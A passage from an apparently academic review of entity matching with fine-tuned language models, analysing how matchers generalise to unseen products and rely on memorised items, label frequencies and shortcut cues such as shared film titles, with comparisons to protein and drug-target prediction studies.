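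Suppose two graphics cards in the training data differ only in memory size. The first stage has to push their offers apart. The model might learn that memory size matters for graphics cards in general, or it might only learn separate positions for the typical wording of these two cards. Both lower the loss, but only the general rule helps with two new cards. Without it, offers for two similar new cards will probably land close together, and the head will wrongly match them. Two differently worded offers for one new card may land near different known products, and the head will wrongly reject them. If the model relies on the positions it learned for known products, both kinds of error should rise.

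With 50% corner cases and the medium training set, R-SupCon's precision fell from 79.0% to 45.7% and its recall from 84.9% to 76.5% as the share of unseen products rose. False alarms increased from about 113 pairs to 455, and missed matches from 75 to 117. Peeters and colleagues conclude that the clusters from the contrastive stage are not useful for telling new products apart.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the contrastive loss. Unlike the other three neural systems, R-SupCon also encodes the two offers separately and keeps the language model frozen while the head is trained. Bi-encoders also did worst in the cross-dataset tests of Zhang and colleagues, so separate encoding could explain some of the gap. Testing a RoBERTa bi-encoder trained on the same offers without the contrastive stage would help settle this.

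### Naming the product instead of comparing two offers

WDC Products also has a multi-class classification version, in which the model assigns a single offer to one of the 500 training products instead of comparing a pair of offers. This suits a company that wants to find offers for its own fixed catalogue. It cannot work for new products, because the model's only outputs are the 500 known products. It would assign an offer for a new phone to one of them, however poor the fit.

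The multi-class scores show how far recognition alone can go on familiar products. With 50% corner cases, the share of offers that each system named correctly was:

| Training size | Word occurrence | RoBERTa | R-SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 68.6% | 40.8% | 85.2% |
| Medium | 76.1% | 61.3% | 89.8% |
| Large | 81.1% | 82.0% | 91.7% |

Random guessing would be correct 0.2% of the time. The word occurrence system learns only which words go with which product, but it beat RoBERTa on the two smaller training sets.

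If its mistakes were independent, a system that names 91.7% of offers correctly would name both offers in a matching pair correctly about 84% of the time (0.917²). The pairwise R-SupCon, trained and tested on the same offers, found 86% of the matches. A matcher could therefore reach roughly this recall on familiar products by recognising each one, without comparing the two offers, though this doesn't prove that R-SupCon works that way.

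### Seen and unseen products differ in more than novelty

The seen products all have at least 7 offers, while the unseen ones have 2 to 6. Peeters and colleagues explain that the split requires the minimum of seven, but they do not discuss whether the two groups differ in other ways. Peeters's dissertation, *Entity Matching using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), describes the same procedure.

Seen and unseen products may differ in difficulty for at least two reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Products that more shops sell are probably better known, so more of them may have appeared in RoBERTa's pretraining text. That would make the unseen products, which have fewer offers, harder. But matches between unseen products may also be easier, because the benchmark makes matches difficult by favouring pairs of offers with dissimilar wording, and products with few offers have fewer pairs to choose from.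 A product with 2 offers has just one possible matching pair, while one with 7 has 21 and one with 15 has 105.

Some of the results fit this second effect. Magellan scored slightly higher on the unseen products than on the familiar ones in eight of the nine combinations. The three cross-encoders found a larger share of the matches among unseen products than among familiar ones in 22 of 27 comparisons, and novelty itself probably doesn't make matches easier to find. If the unseen matches really are easier, novelty lowers performance more than the table above shows.

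But the cross-encoders may also predict "match" more often for products absent from their training data, which would raise both recall and false alarms. In that case, a stricter threshold for those products would recover some of the lost F1. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

The choice of products also affects results, largely independently of the number of offers. On the half-unseen test set with 50% corner cases, RoBERTa trained on the medium set found 86.1% of the matches, compared with 81.3% when all products were seen and 82.4% when all were new. The result for a mixture should fall between those two, so the half-unseen test set probably happens to contain easier matches.

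Models that never trained on WDC Products offer a more direct check of whether the test sets are equally hard. If they are, these models' scores should stay level, because all the products are equally new to them as far as fine-tuning goes. In *BEACON*, Pulsone, Shraga and Goren (2026) tested two such models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the sets with 50% corner cases. Llama 3.1 scored 57.5 on the familiar set and 62.5 on the unseen set, while Jellyfish, a version of Llama fine-tuned on other data tasks, fell from 67.6 to 64.9. Pulsone and colleagues attribute such shifts to differences in the mix and difficulty of the products.

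Differences of three to five points between systems or test sets therefore deserve some caution, but R-SupCon's loss of 25 points is far too large for that explanation. The 2020 experiment chose its 30 new products at random from the same 150, so they had no systematic shortage of offers. Word co-occurrence still lost the most there and Magellan the least.

### More offers or more products

Larger training sets widened the gap between familiar and new products. These are the F1 scores with 50% corner cases:

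| System | Familiar, small training set | Familiar, large | New, small | New, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 68.7 | 82.5 | 65.8 | 71.5 |
| Ditto | 70.2 | 83.9 | 61.8 | 69.4 |
| HierGAT | 61.7 | 81.5 | 59.2 | 71.3 |
| R-SupCon | 78.4 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 57.7 |

RoBERTa gained almost 14 points on familiar products but under 6 on new ones, and nearly all of the gain on new products came from going from small to medium. Going from medium to large more than tripled the number of pairs, but on new products RoBERTa gained only 0.4 points and Ditto lost 0.9. R-SupCon's score on new products hardly changed across sizes.

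Corner cases lowered scores on both familiar and new products, but did not consistently widen the gap between them. With the medium training set, Ditto scored 7.1 points lower on new products than on familiar ones at 20% corner cases, 8.9 lower at 50% and 4.6 lower at 80%. R-SupCon's gap grew slightly, from 23.9 to 26.9 points. The highest score on new products among the six systems was 78.6, which RoBERTa reached with the fewest corner cases and the most training data.

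All three training sizes cover the same 500 products, so the larger ones add offers and pairs but no new products. That may be why they help so little with unseen ones. In his dissertation, Peeters trained BERT on 2.9 million pairs of computer offers, with matching pairs for 60,030 products, after removing every product in the test set of an older benchmark. The model scored 92.2 on that test set, 2.3 points below a BERT fine-tuned on the largest training set for those products. This shows that a model from 2018 could match offers for unseen products well after enough training on others of the same kind. The older test set is easier than WDC Products, though, and because the number of pairs grew along with the number of products, the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

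Pulsone and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed and changed where they came from. They divided WDC Products by category, such as cameras or jewellery, and trained separate RoBERTa matchers for each category on budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. One approach used pairs only from the target category, and another drew pairs at random from all categories. Their own method, BEACON, keeps the category's own pairs and fills the rest of the budget with pairs from other categories. It trains two matchers and averages their outputs. One gets extra pairs that bring the training data closer to the validation data, and the other gets pairs unlike those it already has. Averaged over the ten budgets, with larger categories counting for more, the F1 scores were:

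| Source of training pairs | No unseen products | Half unseen | All unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target category only | 74.6 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| Random, all categories | 71.7 | 68.2 | 65.7 |
| BEACON | 76.3 | 73.9 | 69.7 |

Training on the target category alone worked better than training on random pairs from all categories when the products were familiar, but worse when they were new. Its score fell 11.5 points between the two tests, compared with 6.0 for random pairs and 6.6 for BEACON. Pulsone and colleagues argue that a broad sample teaches the model more general patterns. Repetition could also have contributed, because training on a single category repeats pairs when the category has fewer than the budget allows. The automotive category has about 120 training pairs, so with a budget of 10,000 the model sees each one more than 80 times and could memorise them.

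## Learning the items instead of the comparison

A fine-tuned model can lower its loss on a pair without comparing the two records. It may have learned that one of them usually comes with the label "non-match", or that both look like a product it already knows. This helps with familiar items but is useless or misleading for new ones. The most direct tests for this shortcut come from tasks other than entity matching, in which a model judges two words, two proteins, or a drug and a protein. Hardly any of these tests used fine-tuned language models, so they are better evidence of how the shortcut works than of how often a matcher like Ditto uses it.

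### Splitting the score

For the classification head described earlier, the log-odds of a match are simply $z_1 - z_0$. One can split the log-odds $\ell$ that any model gives a pair $(a, b)$ into three parts:

$$\ell(a,b) = \log\frac{s(a,b)}{1-s(a,b)} = u(a) + v(b) + w(a,b).$$

Here $u(a)$ depends only on the first item and $v(b)$ only on the second, while $w(a,b)$ contains everything that depends on the combination. Requiring $w$ to average to zero over each item's partners makes the split unique. A model that compares two items needs $w$. If $w$ is zero everywhere, the model just adds two separate scores, one for each item.

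That can be enough to fit the training data. Take an invented task in which the model decides whether the first word names a kind of the second:

| First word | Second word | Label | $u$ | $v$ | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | animal | yes | 0 | +2 | 88% |
| salmon | animal | yes | 0 | +2 | 88% |
| dog | river | no | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| salmon | river | no | 0 | −2 | 12% |

All four answers are right, and larger values of $v$ would bring the probabilities as close to 100% and 0% as one likes. But the model ignores the first word, so it also gives "guitar" an 88% chance of being an animal. For "oak" and "tree" it has no values at all, because neither word occurred in training. The log-odds stay at 0 and the probability at 50%. (A real network would give "creature" some of the value it learned for "animal", because the two words have similar vectors. The shortcut can therefore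 reach a little beyond the training items, for better or worse.)

This works because "animal" always comes with "yes" and "river" always with "no". The model only has to learn how often each item had a positive label.

A different kind of memory, the recognition of known products described earlier, suits entity matching better. Let $c_k(a)$ be the probability that the model gives to record $a$ belonging to known product $k$. If it judges the two records independently, its probability of a match is

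$$\sum_k c_k(a)\, c_k(b).$$

This depends on both records, so it belongs to $w$, even though the model never compares the two records' details. For a new product, the model has no $k$ to recognise. Tests that remove the influence of label frequency do not remove this second kind of memory, which limits what we can conclude about entity matching from most of the experiments below.

### Words that sound like categories

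Levy and colleagues (2015) studied classifiers meant to detect relations such as the one between "dog" and "animal". These classifiers used fixed word vectors and were not fine-tuned language models. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) reports Levy and colleagues' finding that the classifiers mostly learned whether a single word is a "prototypical hypernym", a typical category word like "animal". This is called lexical memorisation.

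Some classifiers can only learn the items. For example, a linear classifier trained on the concatenated word vectors $x$ and $y$ has log-odds of $p \cdot x + q \cdot y$ plus a constant, which has the form $u(a) + v(b)$. It can't learn to compare the words, however much training data it gets, because no term in the formula depends on both $x$ and $y$.

In *HyperLex* (2016), an evaluation of how well models judge degrees of "is a type of", regression models gave high scores even to clear negatives such as the pair "plant" and "animal", apparently because "animal" appeared in so many high-scoring training pairs. When the training and test pairs shared no words, almost all the ordinary regression models did no better than methods that used no labels.

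*Improving Hypernymy Detection* points out that if the validation pairs share words with the training pairs, choosing the settings that do best on validation favours memorisation, even if the test words are all new. The validation words therefore need to be kept out of the training data too.

The same paper also partly defends memorisation. It argues that in common applications the model has already seen at least one of the two words in another pair, and that knowing a word is often a category is useful evidence. That seems right as long as the frequencies in the training data reflect the world. If "animal" appears mostly in pairs labelled "yes" only because of how the dataset was assembled, those frequencies will mislead the model in use.

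### Rewired protein networks

By the early 2020s, models that use amino acid sequences to predict whether two proteins interact typically had reported accuracies of 95 to 99%. Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, found these accuracies suspicious because interaction depends on three-dimensional structure. They retrained six deep learning models, none of them a fine-tuned language model, on seven public datasets.

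In two of these datasets, Huang and Pan, most proteins occur only in interacting pairs or only in non-interacting ones. The interacting pairs concentrate on a small number of proteins with many partners, whereas the creators of the datasets drew the non-interacting pairs evenly from all proteins. Bernett and colleagues worked out what a model could achieve from this alone. In Huang, 87% of the interacting test pairs contain a protein with mainly positive training labels, and 86% of the non-interacting ones contain a protein with mainly negative labels. A model that gets all of those right and guesses the rest would reach

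$$0.865 + \frac{0.135}{2} = 0.9325.$$

The same calculation for two other datasets gives figures similarly close to what published models had reported:

| Dataset | Median accuracy in earlier papers | Expected from label frequency alone |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | 98.4% | 93.3% |
| Pan | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| Richoux-strict | 77.3% | 72.8% |

Richoux-strict's test set excludes proteins with many partners, so label frequency helps less there, and accuracy is also lower.

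Bernett and colleagues then rewired the training data but kept the real test pairs. They reassigned the interacting training pairs at random while preserving each protein's expected number of partners. If A interacts with B and C with D, the new data might pair A with D and C with B. These pairs no longer make biological sense, so a model can't learn from them which proteins fit together. In the notation above, rewiring destroys the information about $w$ but preserves the information needed to learn $u$ and $v$.

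Accuracy fell only slightly. The deep models still reached up to 97% and the simple baselines up to 89%.

This shows that label frequency is enough for a high score, at least on the most lopsided datasets. It doesn't prove that the models trained on real data relied on label frequency, since they could have learned something better from better data. The second experiment is stronger evidence on that point. Bernett and colleagues divided the proteins into two blocks so that sequences in one were as dissimilar as possible to those in the other. They trained the models on pairs within the first block and tested them on pairs within the second. All the models did about as well as guessing. On a new dataset built on the same principle, the best of the six models reached 56%.

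Splitting the data this way also halved the training set, but that does not seem to explain the collapse. The models still did very well when they were trained on pairs with one protein from each block and tested on pairs within a single block. That training set was about as large as the one from the first block, but its proteins also occurred in the test pairs.

The block split removes shared proteins and similar sequences together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, though Bernett and colleagues suspected that both did. If protein A resembles A′, B resembles B′, and A′ and B′ interact in the training data, a model can predict that A and B interact without having learned what makes them interact. Simple baselines given only sequence similarities did about as well as most of the deep models on the larger datasets. This is close to the second kind of memory, in which a matcher accepts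 a pair because both records resemble ones from its training data.

The prediction method SPRINT looks for similar stretches of sequence and, according to Bernett and colleagues, doesn't use the number of partners, so it should have failed after rewiring. On large datasets, however, it still reached an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 84%, which they say they cannot fully explain. Rewiring may leave more usable information in the data than intended.

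Lopsided labels are common in this field, but their extent varies. In one dataset that Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues examined, 94.4% of the proteins had only positive or only negative pairs. In their yeast data the share was 14.3%, though many of the other proteins still had more pairs of one kind than the other. They turned sequences into vectors with two protein language models, ProtBert and ESM-2, and trained standard classifiers such as random forests on the vectors without fine-tuning the language models.

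To correct for label frequency, Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues calculated a Matthews correlation coefficient for each protein from its own pairs, then averaged the results. The coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. A model that has learned only how often a protein interacts gives the same answer for all of that protein's pairs and scores 0. The best model scored 0.514 on the usual calculation and 0.319 on the new one. They take the 0.319 as a sign that the models capture some real biology, but allow that other biases may contribute.

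Label frequency could also explain part of this result. Looking at one protein at a time holds $u(a)$ constant, but $v(b)$ still varies from partner to partner. A model that has learned only which partners interact often would therefore score above 0 without learning how two proteins fit together.

### Balancing every item

Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, deal with both items at once. They define an item's degree ratio as the share of its pairs that are positive,

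$$r = \frac{p}{p + n},$$

where $p$ and $n$ are its numbers of positive and negative pairs. They then built classifiers that know nothing except these ratios. One version uses only the target protein's ratio and ignores the drug completely, so every drug gets the same score for a given protein. On a standard test of drug–target prediction, it performed comparably to far more sophisticated models. So did a version that averages the ratios of both items. This is the one-item baseline in its purest form, and no model that needs to know the drug should have trouble beating it.

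Balancing the number of positive and negative pairs in the test set, the usual remedy, doesn't help because one drug can still have ten positive pairs and another ten negative ones. Changing the metric didn't help either. The ratio classifier scored well when Ahmadian and colleagues used ROC curves, precision-recall curves and rankings.

They propose balancing each item separately. Their algorithm starts with the positive pairs and adds negative ones step by step. It favours candidates whose items have had more positive than negative pairs so far, with a weight equal to the sum of $p - n$ over the items in the pair. It then makes many small random changes, adding or removing one positive and one negative pair at a time, and mostly keeps those that raise the average entropy

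$$H = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

without shrinking the dataset too much. An item with a ratio of 0.5 has an entropy of 1. With nine positive pairs and one negative, it drops to 0.47.

It is easy to see why this defeats a model that only adds up item scores. If every item occurs equally often in positive and negative pairs, each $u(a)$ and each $v(b)$ enters both groups the same number of times, so

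$$\sum_{\text{positive}} \big[u(a) + v(b)\big] = \sum_{\text{negative}} \big[u(a) + v(b)\big].$$

The average score is then the same for positive and negative pairs. A classifier that uses only one item from each pair produces identical sets of scores for both, so it does exactly as well as guessing.

On balanced test sets, the ratio classifiers fell close to chance. MIDTI, an advanced drug–target model built on graph networks, also lost most of its lead. CCSynergy, which predicts whether two drugs reinforce each other in a given type of cell, held up better, partly because the labels in its data were more balanced to begin with. None of these models is a fine-tuned language model.

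Ahmadian and colleagues also trained a network on a rotating series of balanced training sets, and its scores changed little between the two kinds of test. Evidently, the balanced pairs were still predictable without label frequencies, and having more negative pairs with popular items did not in itself make the test much harder. In data on which viruses infect which *E. coli* bacteria, the training method also changed which inputs the network relied on. A conventionally trained network depended mostly on rare virus genes, which can identify individual viruses. The network with balanced training made more use of bacterial genes, including those for the cell surface, where viruses attach.

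Ahmadian and colleagues see some value in the degree ratio, since some proteins do bind many drugs, and they recommend balanced tests in addition to ordinary ones. But a model that relies on the ratio will always miss the few drugs that bind an otherwise unresponsive protein, and researchers may be looking for exactly those drugs.

An earlier test applies the same idea on a small scale. The developers of TransformerCPI, a drug–target model, found that models could score misleadingly well by memorising how often particular drug molecules occurred. As Sun and Wang (2026), in *How Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technologies Shape Drug–Drug and Drug–Target Interaction Modeling*, describe it, their label-reversal test uses sets of pairs in which the same drug needs opposite answers. Drug 1 binds protein A but not B, and drug 2 binds B but not A. For a model without $w$,

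$$\ell(1,A) + \ell(2,B) = u(1) + u(2) + v(A) + v(B) = \ell(1,B) + \ell(2,A).$$

With the threshold at even odds, such a model gets all four pairs right only if both terms on the left are positive and both on the right are negative. That is impossible, so it gets at least one pair wrong, however much it has memorised.

Sun and Wang add a test that doesn't require finding such sets. They gave four trained models the same item twice, for example one drug in both positions. A drug doesn't interact with itself, they reason, so the predicted probability should be close to 0. Instead, it was often high, and it tended to be higher for items whose training labels were more often positive, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.63. Squaring these shows that label frequency accounts for 14 to 40% of the variation in the predictions.

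One of the four models, DLM-DTI, is the closest in these biological tests to the matchers discussed here, because it encodes its inputs with pretrained language models. However, a drug–target model has never had to process a drug in place of a protein, so its output for such an input may reveal little about how it handles ordinary pairs. The test also wouldn't work for entity matching, because a record paired with itself is a match.

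### When shuffling the links destroys performance

Some models that work with pairs don't depend on label frequency. In *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026) ran a shuffling experiment much like Bernett and colleagues' and got nearly the opposite result.

Their models complete knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (drug, treats, disease). They are not language models. Most learn one vector per entity and a formula that scores how plausible a triple is. Given a drug, the model ranks all candidate diseases, and given a disease, it ranks all candidate drugs. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so a model that always ranks the right answer second scores 0.5.

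Brière and colleagues shuffled the links between drugs and the diseases they treat, while keeping the number of links per drug and per disease the same. On ShepherdKG, a graph with over five million triples, this lowered the score of a model called RESCAL from 0.27 to 0.02, and the scores of two other models from 0.21 and 0.20 to 0.02. The models could still use the number of links, but that barely helped on its own, so they had evidently learned from the specific links.

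The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the protein results. When a model ranks diseases for one drug, $u(a)$ is the same for every candidate and cancels out. $v(b)$ can only move commonly treated diseases up the list, which rarely singles out the right one. Bernett and colleagues' models only had to give a yes-or-no answer, and in the most lopsided datasets the "no" pairs involved different proteins from the "yes" pairs. How much label frequency helps therefore depends heavily on the choice of negative pairs.

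The collapse was also not universal. On another graph, BioKG, a network called GCNmax fell only from 0.54 to 0.50 after the shuffle, while a related network, GAT, fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Both compute an entity's vector from its neighbours in the graph. Brière and colleagues found that these vectors encode each entity's number of links, but caution that shuffling may have preserved other structure that the networks can use.

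A collapse doesn't rule out other kinds of item memory. Brière and colleagues mention *SynVerse*, a 2025 study of drug combinations by Tasnina and colleagues, in which rewiring also revealed no shortcut. Tasnina and colleagues had to shuffle the strengths of the links as well before they found that the models were using the total strength of each item's links.

A model can pass the shuffling test and still handle new items poorly, as RESCAL did. Its score fell from 0.27 to 0.16 when the test drugs had no known uses in the training data, and to 0.09 when the test diseases had no known treatments there, although these drugs and diseases all still appeared in other kinds of triples. On a separate collection of treatments for rare diseases, it scored 0.016.

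### What an entity matcher could remember

In entity matching, label frequency is usually a weak cue, and sometimes a misleading one. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Product Matching* (2022) notes that two older benchmarks, Abt-Buy and Amazon-Google, each pair product lists from two shops, with duplicates removed from each list. A listing therefore has at most one match in the other shop. If that match is in the training set, all of the listing's test pairs are non-matches, and if it is in the test set, all of the listing's training pairs are non-matches. A model that predicts the label each listing usually had in training would therefore get the matching pairs in the test set wrong.

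When products have many listings, each listing tends to appear in both matching and non-matching pairs. Wang and colleagues drew their matches and non-matches from the same products, with three non-matches for every match. Each training product kept between 6 and 12 listings. If these sizes were evenly spread, every possible match was used, and the non-matches were spread evenly across all listings, then matches made up about 17% of the pairs for a listing from the smallest products and about 30% for one from the largest. A rule based on these shares would always predict "non-match", so it can't explain Ditto's score of 93 on familiar records.

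WDC Products leaves even less room for learning the items instead of the comparison. Every offer in its test sets occurs in exactly one match and, on average, eight non-matches. A rule that uses only one record from each pair could therefore rely only on differences in the number of non-matches.

Product data also naturally contain the structure of the label-reversal test. If two similar phones are each listed in both shop A and shop B, two of the four possible pairs between the shops match and two don't. A model that only adds up item scores can't get all four right.

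Some data contain cues that a model can read from a single record, such as the missing addresses in the early version of the corporate-family benchmark.

A more likely shortcut for matchers is recognising products they saw in training. The scores of Ditto and R-SupCon on familiar and new products are consistent with this, but they are also consistent with the models learning comparison rules specific to the training products.

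Peeters and Bizer (2021), in *Dual-Objective Fine-Tuning of BERT for Entity Matching*, test this more directly, using a fine-tuned language model. Their model, JointBERT, learns both to match pairs of records and to identify the entity each record belongs to, so its training explicitly rewards recognition. Given enough training data, JointBERT's F1 on products seen in training was 1 to 5% higher than that of transformers trained only on matching, but it did worse than the other methods on unseen products.

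So recognition helps on familiar products and seems to hurt on new ones, as one would expect if it displaces comparison. But the experiment shows what happens when a developer adds an incentive to recognise products. It is still unclear how far an ordinary matcher, which has no such incentive, also comes to rely on recognition.

The architecture also doesn't determine whether a model compares offers or recognises products. R-SupCon's classification head, for example, receives the vectors of both offers, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product. Since the head is linear, the two vectors can only contribute to $u$ and $v$, but the difference and the product allow a comparison. Yet if training has placed the offers for each known product close together, a small difference may mean only that both offers resemble the same known product. Cross-encoders like Ditto are even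 less restricted, so they can compare details or recognise products equally well.

Nobody seems to have published a one-record-only baseline for entity matching, though it would be easy to run. One would delete the second record from every training and test pair, fine-tune the same model on the remaining training records, and compare its F1 with that of always answering "match". A clearly higher F1 for the model would mean that single records contain a cue to the label, such as the missing addresses.

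A score near the baseline would not rule out memorised products, however. Recognition only helps when the model sees both records and finds the same known product in each, so a test that hides one record can't detect this shortcut. Balancing the labels of every record wouldn't reveal it either. A better experiment would take pairs of familiar products and replace the brand and model number with invented ones, using the same replacement wherever the original occurs. A matcher that compares the records should lose little accuracy, while one that relies on recognising products should lose more.

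## Relying on matching cues that stop being reliable

A matcher can compare two records and still rely on a shortcut. For example, it might learn to accept any two film records with the same title. This shortcut doesn't require remembering particular films, so it works even on films the model has never seen, as long as different films rarely share a title. Zhang and colleagues studied a dataset in which pairs of different films with the same title are very rare in the training data and common in the test data.

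### How a good cue goes bad

The dataset, Semi-Rel, contains film records from two sources. It has 1,309 training pairs and 437 pairs each for validation and testing, and 41.6% of all pairs are matches. In the training set, 0.5% of the non-matches (about 4 pairs) have identical titles, compared with 28.7% (about 73 pairs) in the test set.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to the title as a cue. Let $T$ stand for "same title", $M$ for a match and $N$ for a non-match:

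$$P(M \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(T \mid M)\,P(M) + P(T \mid N)\,P(N)}.$$

Suppose 90% of matching records have identical titles, and matches are equally common in all parts of the data. For the training set, this gives

$$P(M \mid T) = \frac{0.9 \cdot 0.416}{0.9 \cdot 0.416 + 0.005 \cdot 0.584} \approx 0.992.$$

For the test set, 0.287 replaces 0.005 and the result drops to 0.69. A same-title pair is now a non-match almost a third of the time, up from less than 1%, even though nothing about the matches has changed. Assuming 100% instead of 90% would hardly change the two results, which would be 0.993 and 0.71.

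Training barely penalizes a model for using this cue, since accepting every same-title pair causes about four mistakes on some 760 non-matches. The validation set contains only one same-title non-match, so it would not reveal the problem either. Random splits tend to hide such shortcuts, as the stars and moons example showed and as *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out for fake news and sarcasm detection. The film data reveals the problem only because its split put 73 of the 78 same-title non-matches in the test set, whereas a random split would have put about 16 there.

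Zhang and colleagues give an example of such a pair. Both records have the title "From Time to Time" and the director Julian Fellowes. One has the year 2012, a price of $12.98 and a duration of 95 minutes, while the other has the year 2009 and a duration of 1 hr. 35 min. The dataset labels them a non-match, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different years and durations, but the durations are the same. The records appear to describe the same film, and 2012 may be the year of a DVD release. Either the label is wrong or the dataset treats a disc and a film as different things. One example isn't enough to tell how common this is among the 73 pairs, but it affects how much accepting them should count against a model.

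### Three model sizes on the same films

The film results come from the Qwen3 experiment described earlier, which compared bi-encoders, cross-encoders and generative matchers on nine datasets of products, software, publications, books and films. Zhang and colleagues used models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each size, they fine-tuned the base version, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained to produce vectors for comparing texts. They ran every combination with five random seeds, for a total of 1,215 fine-tuning runs. Each run had at most 400 training steps of 64 pairs and ended early if the validation results stopped improving.

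For the main comparisons, they used the version that worked best for each architecture, which was the base version for both cross-encoders and generative matchers. On seven of the nine datasets these two architectures were almost level, with average F1 scores of 86.7 and 86.9 at 8 billion parameters. They differed clearly only on the films and on a set of book records. The film results were as follows, with the standard deviation across the five runs after each F1 score:

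| Matcher | Parameters | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.6B | 97.6 ± 0.2 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| Cross-encoder | 4B | 89.5 ± 4.7 | 81.7 | 99.6 |
| Cross-encoder | 8B | 85.0 ± 11.4 | 76.4 | 98.7 |
| Generative | 0.6B | 94.0 ± 5.2 | 90.9 | 98.0 |
| Generative | 4B | 88.3 ± 3.1 | 80.7 | 97.7 |
| Generative | 8B | 90.0 ± 5.8 | 83.7 | 98.0 |

Recall stayed near 98% or above throughout, so the losses come from false alarms. The test set has about 182 matches, so the averages correspond to roughly 55 false alarms for the 8B cross-encoder and about 6 for the 0.6B one. If nearly all of these involved records with identical titles, the 8B model accepted around three quarters of the same-title non-matches. If every matching pair shared a title, a rule that looked only at titles would score about 83 on this test, and the 8B cross-encoder did little better on average.

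The 0.6B cross-encoder trained on the same four or so counterexamples and mostly avoided the mistake, so the training data encouraged the title rule but didn't force a model to learn it.

To check that the titles were responsible, Zhang and colleagues redistributed the same-title non-matches so that they made up about 6% of the non-matches in each part of the data. After being fine-tuned on the new training set, both architectures scored about 98 at every size, and scores no longer declined with model size.

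This supports their explanation, but the new split changed the test set as well as the training data. Training now included about 47 same-title non-matches instead of 4, and the test set had only about 15 instead of 73. A model that accepted every same-title pair would score about 96 on the new test set. The models did better than that. The 8B cross-encoder's new precision was 97.4%, or about five false alarms, so it accepted at most a third of the same-title non-matches and had evidently learned to use other evidence too. A cleaner experiment would keep the original test pairs and change only the number of same-title non-matches in training.

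Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, ran a cleaner experiment of this kind on a different task. They studied Tülu 3, an open assistant model based on Llama 3.1, which tends to deny true facts when a question has a certain form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may answer that he didn't. Its training data contains about 250 questions about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers that correctly reject them. Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of these examples and of questions about true inventions. The models made fewer false denials when the rejections were removed or when true inventions with ordinary answers were added. In every case, they still rejected over 90% of the false inventions. Adding counterexamples can therefore weaken a cue while preserving the behaviour that the original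 examples were meant to teach.

### Books described in unfamiliar ways

In the book dataset, Semi-Heter, the problem is instead that 82% of matching test pairs have unseen combinations of attributes. In one such pair, the first record lists ten attributes, including the title, authors, edition, language and ISBN, while the second has only a title, publisher, page count and ISBN. An ISBN identifies a particular edition of a book, so a model that had learned to compare ISBNs wherever they appear should be able to recognize this pair as a match.

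| Matcher | Parameters | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | 0.6B | 58.7 ± 0.6 | 94.2 | 42.6 |
| Cross-encoder | 4B | 62.8 ± 16.9 | 94.0 | 48.9 |
| Cross-encoder | 8B | 65.1 ± 14.4 | 94.7 | 51.1 |
| Generative | 0.6B | 73.2 ± 14.0 | 97.2 | 60.3 |
| Generative | 4B | 88.8 ± 3.9 | 97.7 | 81.5 |
| Generative | 8B | 91.5 ± 2.9 | 99.4 | 84.8 |

The smallest cross-encoder barely beat the F1 of about 55 that answering "match" every time would give here. Larger generative matchers did much better than smaller ones. The cross-encoders' average scores also rose with size, but the 4B and 8B runs varied so much that the gain is uncertain.

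Zhang and colleagues then made a new split in which only 17% of the matching test pairs had unseen combinations. The cross-encoders' recall rose to 96–97% at every size, which closed the gap with the generative matchers.

Again, much of this gain could come from an easier test. Suppose the 8B cross-encoder originally found every match with a familiar combination of attributes. To reach a total recall of 51%, it must also have found about 40% of the matches with unseen combinations. At those same rates, its recall on the new test set would be 90%, because fewer of the combinations there are unseen. Under this assumption, the easier test explains most of the rise. The measured recall is 96%, which suggests that the new training data also helped with combinations that were still unseen.

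### Missed matches and false alarms

The film models accepted too many pairs and the book models accepted too few. A simple rule that accepts a pair whenever some cue $C$ is present helps explain why. Its precision is $P(M \mid C)$ and its recall is $P(C \mid M)$, where $M$ means that the pair is a true match.

In the film data, the cue, a shared title, became more common among non-matches. This raises $P(C \mid N)$ in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so precision falls. Recall depends only on the matches, which still tend to share a title.

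For the books, the evidence for a match was often present, but not in a form the model had learned to use. In effect, $P(C \mid M)$ fell, which lowered recall. Precision barely fell because the model could still correctly reject non-matches without new evidence. The 8B cross-encoder's averages correspond to only four or five false alarms. If it had found all of the roughly 158 matches with the same number of false alarms, its precision would have been 97% instead of 95%.

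In a catalogue, a false match merges two different films into one entry, while a missed match leaves the same book listed twice. A developer could reduce the missed matches by lowering the threshold, if the overlooked pairs score higher than most non-matches. But the validation pairs have the same attribute combinations as the training pairs, so a developer testing on them would see no reason to lower it.

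### Do larger models rely more on shortcuts?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models "tend to rely more heavily on shortcut learning". Their evidence is the film dataset, one of nine, and it has several weaknesses.

The first is the spread between runs. The 8B cross-encoders' scores had a standard deviation of 11.4, and some fell much further than others, perhaps because only some runs learned the title rule. A t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the drop from 0.6B to 4B, but about 0.07 for the bigger drop from 0.6B to 8B. The scores at 4B and 8B aren't reliably different. The generative matchers show no steady trend, and the bi-encoders improved on the same films, from 80.5 at 0.6B to 85.6 at 8B.

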